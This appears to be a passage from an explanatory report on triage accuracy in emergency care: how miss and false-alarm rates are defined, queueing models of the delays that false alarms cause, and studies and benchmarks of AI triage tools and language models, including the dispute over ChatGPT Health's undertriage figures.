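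Other published figures differ. According to *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®*, the American College of Surgeons accepted 30% to 50% overtriage until it tightened its recommendations in 2014. *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* still gives the upper limit as 50%. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* adds a Dutch undertriage limit of 10% and reports that no inclusive trauma system meets either undertriage limit while keeping overtriage at an acceptable level. The college released a new edition of its standards, *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient*, in October 2026. A hospital that wants to use the older numbers should first check them against the current edition.

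The bigger problem is that the percentages depend on which patients are in the denominator. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* (Linder, Holmberg and colleagues, 2019) covered five Swedish hospitals where severely injured patients are supposed to get a full trauma team. Under the hospitals' old criteria, 50 of the 93 severely injured patients (53.8%) didn't get one. Those 50 made up only 4.8% of the 1,037 patients without a full team, which is just inside the college's limit.

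When the hospitals adopted new criteria, the number of missed patients fell to 39. But staff also called out far fewer limited teams for minor injuries, so only 551 patients were without a full team, and the undertriage rate rose to 7.1%. This method can make a hospital appear more dangerous simply because it sends fewer limited teams to people with minor injuries. The share of severely injured patients without a full team is a better guide to safety, and it barely changed, at 49.4%.

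The overtriage rate also depends on which group of patients it is calculated from. Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, found that 28,494 patients with minor injuries in Ontario went straight to a trauma centre. They made up 12.3% of patients with minor injuries, but 52.9% of the patients who arrived directly at trauma centres.

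In the example of 10,000 visits, whether the tool meets the trauma limits at the high threshold depends on the choice of denominators. The tool misses 20% of emergencies, but only 0.7% of the patients it doesn't flag are emergencies. It flags 10% of non-urgent patients, but 80% of the patients it flags are non-urgent. A vendor could use the 0.7% and 10% figures to claim that the tool meets both limits, while a critic could use the 20% and 80% figures to claim that it fails both.

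A limit on the share of emergencies missed is also a poor substitute for judging how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues make this point about requirements such as "at least 90% sensitivity", which sound reasonable but can require very different thresholds depending on the tool and on how common the condition is. With a weak tool, detecting each of the last few emergencies may add hundreds of false alarms.

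### How far to lean towards caution

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue for strongly favouring caution because a single catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. They consider missing a bleed around the brain orders of magnitude worse than an unnecessary scan. They also argue that a clinician who knows little about a patient should be quicker to investigate, since the patient may not have mentioned an important detail, such as a headache that peaked within seconds.

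That work is about LLMs that triage patients with little or no clinician involvement. There is another reason for caution when the tool advises a nurse. A false alarm is usually easier to correct than a miss, because a flagged patient soon sees a doctor.

Missing information is a reason to correct the risk estimate more than to change the threshold. If patients with sparse histories have emergencies more often than the tool predicts, someone should ask them more questions or raise their estimated risk. Lowering the threshold for everyone would also flag patients whom the nurse has already assessed thoroughly.

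Weighting a missed emergency several hundred times or more as heavily as a false alarm is hard to defend for general triage, because it would often justify flagging everyone. Gabriel and Olawuyi encountered this problem when they set the penalty for a missed emergency at 50 and kept the penalty for an unnecessary referral low. A rule that referred every patient immediately then scored better than all three LLMs. Their exact scores are doubtful, because under a different set of penalties, the errors they report for Claude Sonnet 4.6 add up to at most 0.9 per patient, not the 1.91 they give. If every patient is flagged as an emergency, the sickest wait behind everyone who arrived earlier. The calculation fails because it treats the harm of a false alarm as fixed, although that harm rises as the department fills up.

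The typical miss is also much less harmful than the worst one. In the Kaiser departments, undertriaged high-acuity patients waited only 8 minutes longer on average. C_under should be an average over all misses, including those that someone catches in time. Suppose one miss in 50 causes a death or lasting injury that a flag would have prevented, and the other 49 do no harm. If that death or injury is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the average miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

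How much more a missed emergency should count than a false alarm probably depends on the condition. It should count much more for a suspected torn aorta, where an hour's delay may kill and no quick test will catch the mistake. The case for such a large difference is weaker for a general urgency score, because many of the patients classed as emergencies would have come to no harm while waiting.

### Who sets the ratio

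A man considering a prostate biopsy can decide for himself how much worse a missed cancer would be than an unnecessary biopsy, because he bears the harm of both errors. In an emergency department, the patient whose emergency the tool misses is usually not the one who waits longer because of a false alarm. Asking patients for their preferences won't settle how to weigh the two errors, since most would prefer to be seen first.

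Doctors also disagree about this balance. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries chose risk thresholds ranging from 5% to 40% for major surgery on a possible ovarian cancer. The lowest threshold implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as unnecessary major surgery, and the highest implies that it is only 1.5 times as bad. Emergency doctors may well differ as widely about triage.

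If a hospital doesn't decide how heavily to weigh a missed emergency against a false alarm, it accepts the ratio implied by the developer's default threshold. Gabriel and Olawuyi, whose research centre belongs to a company that runs a clinical AI platform, wrote their own cost matrices. They give reasons for the values, such as the strain on referral hospitals, but don't derive them from patient outcomes. A developer knows the tool but has no particular authority to decide how long some of a hospital's patients should wait for the sake of others. The hospital's clinicians and managers should make that decision, ideally with patients involved, and record the ratio and their reasons for it.

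Hospital staff may not need to agree on exactly how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* sets a range of thresholds in advance, from 5% to 30%, and reports net benefit across the whole range, because a single threshold would not show how much the result depends on one person's preference. A hospital could do the same before seeing a tool's results. In the example of 10,000 visits, the high threshold does better than the low threshold, and better than flagging everyone or nobody, at any ratio from 5 to 48 false alarms per missed emergency, so a cautious doctor who says 40 and a bed manager who says 10 would choose the same setting.

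## How do false alarms delay other patients?

A false alarm moves a patient up the queue, and everyone that patient overtakes waits longer. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the added delay, which depends heavily on how busy the department is.

### Why a new order doesn't shorten the queue

Suppose two patients are waiting for one doctor and each needs ten minutes. If a nurse swaps them, one waits ten minutes less and the other ten minutes more. A series of such swaps can put a longer queue of these patients in any order, so reordering them doesn't reduce the total waiting time.

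*On Kleinrock's Theorem* (Dijkstra, 1982) uses this argument as a short proof of a law from *A conservation law for a wide class of queueing disciplines* (Kleinrock, 1965). The exact law allows for unequal treatment times. If each patient's wait is multiplied by the length of that patient's treatment, the sum of these products is the same whatever order the patients are treated in. If a patient who needs 20 minutes moves ahead of one who needs five, the first waits five minutes less and the second waits 20 minutes more. The changes in the products cancel out (20 × 5 and 5 × 20), but the total waiting time rises by 15 minutes.

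The average wait is shortest when quick cases go first, which is one argument for a separate fast area for simple complaints. Urgent patients often need long treatment, so putting them first may lengthen the average wait even if every triage level is correct. Most people would accept a longer average wait, because an hour's wait is worse for someone with sepsis than for someone with a sprain.

The law assumes that the doctor is never idle while someone waits and finishes each patient before starting the next. It also assumes that the order in which patients are seen doesn't change who arrives or how long treatment takes.

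### One clinician who is busy 90% of the time

Suppose a clinician treats patients one at a time, for ten minutes on average. Treatment times follow an exponential distribution, so many treatments are short and a few are long. Patients arrive at random, about 5.4 an hour, which keeps the clinician busy 90% of the time. One patient in ten is urgent.

The formulas below come from Virtamo, in *Priority queues*. In them, ρ is the load (0.9) and ρ₁ is the part of the load that flagged patients account for. R is the average time a new arrival waits for the clinician to finish with the current patient. Here R is 9 minutes, because the clinician is busy 90% of the time and then has ten minutes left on average. (A new arrival is more likely to turn up during a long treatment than a short one.)

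- First come, first served: W = R / (1 − ρ)
- Flagged patients: W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)
- Unflagged patients: W₂ = R / ((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ))

A flagged patient waits for the current patient and for any flagged patients already in the queue. An unflagged patient waits for all of these, for the unflagged patients who came earlier, and for every flagged patient who arrives in the meantime.

Without a tool, the average wait is 9 / 0.1 = 90 minutes. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags nine in ten urgent patients and one in ten of the others, which is 18% of all patients. So ρ₁ is 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162, and flagged patients wait 9 / 0.838, or about 11 minutes. The rest wait ten times as long. If specificity drops to 60%, the tool flags 45% of patients.

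| | No tool | 90% specificity | 60% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait if flagged | – | 11 min | 15 min |
| Wait if not flagged | – | 107 min | 151 min |
| Average wait, urgent patients | 90 min | 20 min | 29 min |
| Average wait, all patients | 90 min | 90 min | 90 min |

The additional false alarms lengthen the wait by only four minutes for urgent patients whom the tool catches, but by 44 minutes for those it misses, who are in the slow group. At 60% specificity, the missed patients wait an hour longer than they would have without any tool. They wait 97 minutes longer than caught patients at 90% specificity and 136 minutes longer at 60%. Overtriage thus makes undertriage more dangerous, and a hospital that checks the two error rates separately will overlook this.

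False alarms also limit the benefit of lowering the decision threshold. If lowering the threshold cuts specificity from 90% to 60%, sensitivity must rise from 90% to more than 96% for urgent patients as a group to wait less.

Triage by nurses is a fairer comparison than first-come, first-served, because departments don't really work that way. If nurses triaged with the accuracy that Sax and colleagues measured at Kaiser (66% sensitivity, 83% specificity), urgent patients in this model would wait 45 minutes on average. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity would reduce that to 29 minutes and miss far fewer urgent patients. But each patient it missed would wait 151 minutes instead of 112.

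### How far to trust the model

The results depend strongly on the load. If the clinician is busy 70% of the time instead of 90%, unflagged patients wait 27 minutes at 90% specificity and 34 at 60%, so the extra false alarms delay a missed patient by only seven minutes. A tool that does little harm at quiet times may therefore do considerable harm when the department is busy.

Patients wait less in larger departments at the same load. If two clinicians shared twice as many patients, the average wait would be about 43 minutes, although unflagged patients would still wait ten times as long as flagged ones. Virtamo notes that the formulas are hard to extend to several servers unless all treatment times follow the same exponential distribution. The conservation law can also fail. In a version of Dijkstra's counterexample, two doctors have three patients who arrive together and need 10, 10 and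 20 minutes of treatment. Treating all three takes 20 minutes if the longest case starts immediately, but 30 if it starts last.

The model also keeps an urgent patient in the slow group for the whole wait. In practice, a nurse may move up a patient who is getting worse or has waited for hours, which shortens the longest waits. Patients arrive in surges, so the load may exceed 100% for part of the day, and the queue grows during that time.

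Some patients give up waiting and leave. *Reduced Functional Bed Capacity Due to Inpatient Boarding* reports that among the worst-performing US hospitals, the share of patients who left without being seen rose from 4.4% in January 2020 to 10.0% in December 2021. Each departure shortens the queue, which looks like an improvement even if the patient who left had an unrecognized emergency.

The model is therefore more useful for showing which patients are delayed, and how sharply their delays increase with crowding, than for predicting the length of delays at a particular hospital.

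### Software that reorders scans

Scan-prioritising software fits the model better than triage does, because a radiologist's reading list is a queue with one or two people working through it. FDA researchers have built a framework for estimating the software's effects.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, compared reading lists with and without software that looks for one disease. They assumed that radiologists interrupt their work when a flagged scan arrives. In their main example, one radiologist is busy 80% of the time and takes ten minutes per scan, 10% of scans show the disease, and the software has 95% sensitivity and 88% specificity. The software shortens the average wait for patients with the disease, which is 40 minutes without it, by about 36 minutes. (The text also mentions a saving of about an hour, which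 can't be right if the wait was only 40 minutes.) In a quiet clinic, where the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, the saving is about two minutes.

The 36 minutes is an average over patients the software catches and patients it misses. By the same kind of formula, a missed patient would wait about 50 minutes, ten minutes longer than without the software. Thompson and colleagues also varied the threshold for flagging scans. As the software flags more scans, the time saved first grows and then shrinks. It reaches zero when every scan is flagged, because the list is then back in its original order.

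This first version counts only patients with the disease that the software looks for. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) extended it to include patients with other urgent conditions, and reading lists on which several tools run at once. They simulated a radiologist who takes 30 minutes to read each brain scan and is busy 80% of the time. One tool looks for strokes caused by a blocked large artery, but no tool looks for subdural haemorrhage (bleeding between the brain and the skull).

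Patients with a blocked artery save the most time when the tool's false-positive rate is about 20%. At that rate, patients with a subdural bleed are delayed by less than about 15 minutes. At higher rates, patients with a blocked artery save less time, and the delay for patients with a subdural bleed grows to about 50 minutes.

The 50-minute figure is close to a worst case. Virtamo's formulas give a delay that long only if the tool flags nearly every scan it checks. At the average accuracy of the 12 FDA-cleared tools for this kind of stroke (92% sensitivity and 91% specificity), the formulas give a delay of six or seven minutes, on top of a wait that is already two hours in this set-up. Stroke patients wait well over an hour less, so a hospital would probably accept the added delay.

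Using AI to prioritise scans looks less attractive when a second tool is added. In another simulation, one tool is designed to detect blocked arteries and the other subdural bleeds, but neither is designed to detect subarachnoid haemorrhage, the bleed around the brain. Mastrianni and colleagues treated subarachnoid bleeds as more urgent than subdural bleeds, yet the software puts subdural bleeds first. The formulas suggest a delay of 20 minutes or slightly more for patients with subarachnoid bleeds. A less specific subdural tool would help these patients because it would flag some of their scans by mistake.

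Hospitals can put all flagged scans in one fast queue or rank them by disease. Ranking saves a little more time for patients with the top-ranked disease, but it does not help patients whose disease no tool is designed to detect.

The simulation of a single tool has been compared with hospital data, but nobody has yet checked the simulation of several tools against a real reading list. Both simulations use one radiologist, which maximizes the time saved and the delays. A doctor who suspects a bleed can also phone to ask for an immediate reading, so patients whose condition neither the software nor the doctor suspects are the most exposed to delay.

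### When false alarms also use up staff time

In a real department, a false alarm may change how much care a patient receives as well as the order in which patients are treated. A patient flagged for possible sepsis may get blood tests, a monitored bed and repeated checks by a nurse, none of which they would have received at level 4. This extra care takes time, so the earlier assumption of fixed treatment times no longer holds and the total waiting time rises.

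A small increase in the time spent on each false alarm can lengthen waits considerably. In the example with 60% specificity, if each false alarm takes 11 minutes of the clinician's time instead of ten, the load rises from 90% to about 93%. Unflagged patients then wait 255 minutes instead of 151, and the average wait for all patients rises from 90 minutes to 148. If each false alarm takes just over three extra minutes, the load reaches 100% and the queue never stops growing. With 90% specificity there are far fewer false alarms, so one extra minute on each lengthens the wait for unflagged patients only from 107 minutes to 120.

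When an emergency department is near full load, each extra minute spent on one patient delays many later patients. At 90% load, that minute adds about 90 minutes to their combined waiting time, compared with about eight minutes at 70% load.

Crowding makes both false alarms and missed cases more harmful. A busy department could raise its alert threshold to save staff time, or lower it because a missed patient will wait longer, and it isn't obvious which is better. A hospital would have to work this out from its own figures.

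Beds and rooms can run out before staff time does. According to the University of Bristol, a 2026 study of corridor care in 165 UK emergency departments found that, at the worst point, one department in four had no resuscitation cubicle free for a new critically ill patient. A false alarm that puts a patient in the last free cubicle may do more harm than dozens that only change the order in which waiting patients are seen.

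It is unclear how much additional care AI false alarms trigger. Overtriaged patients at Kaiser had longer stays, but part of the extra time was probably spent waiting, and no AI was involved. AI triage can also shorten stays, as happened after one tool was introduced.

### Do long waits cost lives?

Most of the evidence on deaths concerns boarding (the wait for an inpatient bed) or the total time spent in the department.

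*Overnight Stay in the Emergency Department and Mortality in Older Patients* (Roussel, Teissandier and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,598 patients aged 75 or over who were admitted through 97 French emergency departments in December 2022. Of those who spent the night in the emergency department, 15.7% died in hospital, compared with 11.1% of those who reached a ward before midnight. After adjustment, the overnight group's risk of dying in hospital was 39% higher (95% confidence interval 7% to 81%), and among patients who needed help with daily activities it was 81% higher. Falls were about twice as common in the overnight group, and hospital infections were also more frequent. Both could plausibly contribute to the higher mortality.

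*Overnight Stay in the Emergency Department and In-Hospital Mortality Among Elderly Patients* (Fabbri, Tascioglu and colleagues, 2025) found no such link between overnight stays and death in 20,009 admissions to one Italian hospital over six years. One possible reason is that three simultaneous respiratory epidemics had overwhelmed the French departments, where 44% of the patients studied stayed overnight, compared with 15% in Italy. Fabbri and colleagues resampled their data to make overnight stays as common as in France, but resampling can't reproduce the conditions of a night when nurses have three times as many patients to look after.

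Two large English studies had similar findings to the French one. ONS's *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) covers 6.7 million people and excludes those triaged as needing immediate care. Compared with patients who spent two hours in the department, the odds of dying within 30 days of leaving were 1.6 times as high after six hours and 2.1 times as high after 12.

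Waiting can explain only part of this. For patients with an eye complaint, the odds after 12 hours were 7.9 times as high, and waiting is unlikely to make an eye problem that deadly. More probably, most people with eye complaints go home quickly, and those who stay for 12 hours are the few in whom doctors suspect something worse. The same bias must affect the other groups to some degree.

Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), in *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding*, studied about 49,000 medical admissions at three English departments. Each additional four hours of boarding was associated with 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days and 8.6 more hours on the ward afterwards. Because longer ward stays delay beds for other patients, boarding may cause more boarding.

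They also measured how boarding affected other patients, which is closer to the question of false alarms. In a department with 25 beds, five more boarding patients were associated with ambulances arriving 7.9 minutes later at emergencies of the second-highest category. *Boarding and the crowding tax*, a St Emlyn's commentary by emergency physicians, reports that patients who eventually went home stayed 11.7 minutes longer. Boarders caused little delay until they filled about a quarter of the beds, after which delays grew faster and faster, as queueing theory predicts.

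The link between boarding and death seems less settled than St Emlyn's considers it. Howlett and colleagues had no measure of how ill patients were on arrival, and sicker patients may wait longer for a bed. Altamura, Nurchis and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Department Boarding and Mortality*, pooled 20 studies and concluded that the combined figures do not establish how long a wait is dangerous or whether boarding causes deaths. Pooled mortality was 21.8% at 12 hours of boarding, but it fell to 3.9% when they removed one study.

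The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) estimates that long waits were associated with 15,860 deaths in England in 2025. The estimate assumes one extra death for every 72 patients who wait eight to 12 hours before admission, a ratio based on patients from 2016 to 2018. It is a rough indication of scale, because any bias in the ratio carries over to the total. Still, long boarding probably kills some patients, because the associations between long waits and deaths in England are large and frail people can easily come to harm on a trolley.

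None of these studies involved AI, and they provide little evidence about the wait to first see a doctor, which is what triage errors mainly affect. *Risk assessment in the first fifteen minutes*, an older cohort study, found that this wait did not predict death in hospital, with or without adjustment for vital signs. Deaths from crowding are therefore a stronger argument against false alarms that lead to unnecessary admissions than against those a doctor dismisses after a short examination. If Howlett and colleagues' associations are causal, five unnecessarily admitted patients waiting for beds in a 25-bed department would add about 12 minutes to the stay of every patient who is sent home.

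## How often do AI tools misjudge urgency in tests?

Researchers usually test triage tools on past records or written cases, where a wrong answer harms nobody. In two such tests from 2026, leading language models gave 13% to 41% of patients too low an urgency level. The range is wide partly because the tests differ in what information the tool is given, how it must answer and whose judgement counts as correct.

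### Risk scores on past records

Researchers test a risk score by applying it to the information available at triage and checking whether the patients it ranked highest later became critically ill. In their October 2026 review, Ashour and colleagues found only four such studies that were similar enough to pool. All four covered adults and were published between 2018 and 2021.

The models' pooled AUC was 0.874, compared with 0.740 to 0.797 for conventional triage in the same four studies. Part of that gap comes from the comparison itself, because developers trained the models to predict critical illness, while a nurse's triage level also reflects pain and the tests a patient will need. A five-level scale also gives many patients the same level, and the AUC counts each tie as half right.

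The pooled figure may also be slightly too high, because when a study didn't name a main model, the reviewers used the one with the highest AUC in the test data. Results also varied a good deal between studies. A new study's AUC would probably fall between 0.803 and 0.922 (the review's prediction interval), and the lower end of that range is barely above the best result for conventional triage.

The reviewers calculated their projection of 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits from sensitivity, specificity and the share of patients who are critically ill. Where a study didn't report that share, they typically assumed 5% to 10%. At 5%, 10,000 visits include 500 critically ill patients, so 12 to 38 fewer misses would mean sensitivity rose by 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points. At 10%, the rise would be half as large. Either would be a modest gain,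 given that nurses at Kaiser placed about a third of critically ill patients at level 3 or below.

Ashour and colleagues conclude that these results don't show the models are ready for use. Few studies checked calibration or tested the model at another hospital, and a good AUC doesn't show that patients fare better.

### Language models that read the whole case

*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (November 2026) introduces a testing framework called SAFE-Triage and applies it to two designs of a triage tool for patients at home. In one, GPT-5.2 did the whole job. In the other, a statistical model chose the ESI level from the patient's age, sex, medical history, complaint and a list of yes-or-no symptoms, and a language model handled the wording. The researchers compared the ESI levels from both designs with those that nurses had recorded for 10,030 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston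 hospital.

| | GPT-5.2 | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the nurse | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Undertriage of level 1 patients | 67.1% | 85.1% |
| Undertriage of acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |

The statistical model did worse even though the team tested it on the patients they had used to build it. It treated any symptom missing from the notes as absent, which makes patients look healthier than they are. But it was more consistent. When the researchers ran 40 cases 20 times each, it gave each case the same urgency level every time, while GPT-5.2 gave its most common answer in 85% of runs. A hospital that checks only for consistency could therefore choose the more dangerous tool.

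GPT-5.2 placed two thirds of level 1 patients too low, but nearly all of them at level 2. Neither design received vital signs, which the nurses had, and a nurse can recognise many level 1 patients by sight. Patients who aren't breathing also can't enter their own symptoms on a phone. The neurological figure is more worrying, because many people with an early stroke can still describe what is wrong.

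The overtriage figures provide little evidence about minor illness, because the hospital admitted every patient in the sample and only 43 of the 10,030 had a level of 4 or 5.

*ELICITED*, from August 2026, used emergency records from the same hospital to simulate conversations between a triage clinician and a patient. Eleven models then read finished conversations and assigned ESI levels. GPT-5.6 undertriaged 37.3% of patients and Claude Fable 5 undertriaged 41.3%. The other nine, which anyone can download, undertriaged between 33.7% and 62.1%.

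GPT-5.6's undertriage rate here was almost three times as high as GPT-5.2's, even though GPT-5.6 is newer and the conversations usually included vital signs. The difference is probably due more to the tests than to the models. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* used cases based on notes that may include a doctor's interpretation, and all those patients were ill enough to be admitted.

GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made large errors less often than several of the smaller models. They were also less confident when they gave level 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as level 1 or 2 than when they were right. Most of the other models that made enough of these errors to judge were at least as confident in them as in their correct answers. A hospital could have a senior nurse review every case in which the model is unsure, but with many of the smaller models this would miss the worst errors. Hospitals may prefer smaller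 models for privacy because they can run them on their own computers.

### When the evidence arrives turn by turn

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models revise a triage level when new information emerges, as a nurse may when a patient mentions halfway through the interview that the headache came on within a second. The tests, run in September, covered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and two sizes each of the downloadable models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

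The team measured agreement with the correct ESI level using quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large errors more than small ones. A score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Given the complete record, the models scored between 0.59 for GPT-5.5 and 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6. Every model did worse when it read a conversation based on the record instead. Agreement was about as good after the first four turns of the conversation, in which the patient states the main complaint, as at the end.

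The researchers deleted or moved parts of the conversations to find out which turns mattered. Deleting the first four turns lowered agreement throughout, while deleting later ones made almost no difference. Putting the first four back at the end restored agreement.

The models picked up the later information but seem to have weighed it wrongly. When the team removed the opening turns and asked for warning signs, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each identified an average of 3.8 per level 1 case and 1.8 per level 5 case. But in the four downloadable models, whose internal probabilities the team could read, the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on.

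*ELICITED* suggests that the later turns of a conversation contain useful information. A simple statistical classifier that received each new fact as the patient disclosed it became more accurate over the conversation, reaching 59% after ten rounds, compared with 42% for always guessing the most common urgency level.

Three clinicians also read 50 of the simulated conversations. Like the models, they could choose when to commit to an urgency level. The clinicians generally waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The best model, the larger Gemma 4, scored 0.30, compared with 0.28 for GPT-5.5 and 0.22 for Claude Opus 4.6. The sample had similar numbers of patients at most levels, which makes high agreement easier than in a real waiting room for both clinicians and models. Srirag and colleagues ran the main test with the models' extended reasoning switched off, but switching it on didn't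 help the larger models.

This weakness matters most for a tool that conducts the interview or listens to it. Such a tool may also fail to ask for the information it needs. After ten rounds of questioning a simulated patient, the models in *ELICITED* had obtained only 58% to 68% of the information the patient could have given.

### Choosing a level or writing a reply

A model can also pick the right urgency level from a list but give less urgent advice in its own words. *AcuityBench* measures this on 527 cases with a clear answer, using four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The cases come from people deciding whether to seek care, not from patients at a triage desk. Each of the 12 models answered every case both from the list and in its own words. The table shows results for four of them.

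| | Undertriage, level from a list | Undertriage, free reply | Overtriage, level from a list | Overtriage, free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | 25.6% | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 16.5% | 18.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.5% | 28.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% |

All 12 models undertriaged more and overtriaged less when they wrote free-form replies. In emergencies, these replies often began by suggesting a call to the doctor or a visit to urgent care, and gave the reasons to go to an emergency department only further down. Another model, GPT-4.1, assigned each reply an urgency level. It agreed with human readers at least as often as they agreed with each other, so errors in its ratings are unlikely to explain the whole shift.

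An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate among the sickest patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, scored each model's 150 answers to questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4.7% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Among each model's 50 answers about high-risk cases, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

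### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which answers the public's health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it within days. In February, they reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) that it undertriaged 52% of emergencies. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), gave the figure as more than half.

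The team wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood results. They then wrote 16 variants of each version, for a total of 960 prompts. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. Three physicians set the correct answers on the four-level scale that *AcuityBench* later adopted. ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter from A to D and couldn't ask questions.

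In 65% of its answers for patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended more urgent care than they needed, mostly by one level, but it sent none of them to an emergency department. The 52% comes from four vignettes, the only ones in the main test for which the emergency department was the sole correct answer. They covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists the errors for each, along with four textbook emergencies that the team tested separately.

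| Answers that were not urgent enough | With measurements | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Counting all six illnesses together would have given a rate of 33 of 192, or 17%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose. Testing 16 variants of a vignette is also more like testing one patient 16 times than testing 16 patients.

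ChatGPT Health missed the urgency of ketoacidosis only when it had the blood results. It often named the condition correctly but then described the patient's other results as reassuring. In a case of suicidal thoughts, a banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 answers when the patient gave only symptoms, but in none when the prompt added normal laboratory results. In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of answers that changed urgency level from 3% to 13%, although nearly all of these stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

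OpenAI told Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service and that the company continuously updates the model.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of the result came from the test itself. They began with 17 cases of their own. On their asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the emergency department in 0 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 went from 4 to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right every time in both formats. Across all 17 cases, the models did 6.4 percentage points better with ordinary patient messages and free answers. An early version of the paper concluded that the format, not the models' ability,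 caused the failures.

A second experiment didn't support that conclusion. The team ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, in four formats with the same medical facts.

| Format | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, the four emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
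| Patient-style message, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text didn't improve the results overall, and the results on the emergencies looked much worse with it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues dropped the general claim, changed the paper's title, and now argue that the format can improve or worsen the results.

Much of the 50% depends on how one scores advice to be seen the same day. In the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the models told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scale has no level for "today", so the models that judged the answers often scored this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". This scoring accounts for all the free-text misses in the four emergencies. The advice covers patients who have no meter, but it could still be dangerous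 for someone who doesn't read to the end. *AcuityBench* found the same softening across far more cases, so it isn't limited to these four vignettes.

The reply shows that 52% is not a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, but it doesn't account for the asthma error. In the version with measurements, the six models in the second experiment chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health had responded to the same prompt by advising a wait of 24 to 48 hours. A plausible reason is that ChatGPT Health used a weaker model. The study's log lists GPT-5-mini as the model behind the service, and GPT-5-mini had the third-highest undertriage rate of the 12 models in *AcuityBench* when choosing from a list.

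Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself because OpenAI didn't offer it in Australia. They also couldn't determine whether a new format changed the models' advice or only its score, because the models generated a new answer for each format.

The asthma case without measurements is harder to judge. Ramaswamy and colleagues had removed the measurements, including an early sign of failing breathing, but kept the label "emergency". The six models chose the emergency department in no more than a third of runs in any format, and ChatGPT Health did so once in 16. The models may share a blind spot, or the label may be too strict. A physician who audited the answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't think the emergency department was the only defensible choice for a patient who could still speak in full sentences.

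### Whose answer counts as correct?

Every test of triage needs a standard for the correct urgency level, and a tool's result can depend on which standard is used. Suppose a woman arrives with a sudden headache and the nurse gives her level 3. An expert panel reads the notes and chooses level 2, which is more urgent, because a sudden headache can mean a bleed around the brain. Her scan is normal and she goes home. A tool that gave her level 2 would be overtriaging by the nurse's standard, correct by the panel's, and raising a false alarm by the standard of her outcome.

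**The nurse's level** is the easiest reference standard to obtain, and both *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* and *ELICITED* use it. But even a perfect tool would score badly by this standard. At Kaiser, nurses rated 28.9% of patients too high by the researchers' rules, so a tool that gave those patients the correct level would appear to undertriage all of them. The 13% and 41% in the tests above therefore include an unknown number of cases in which the model was right and the nurse was wrong.

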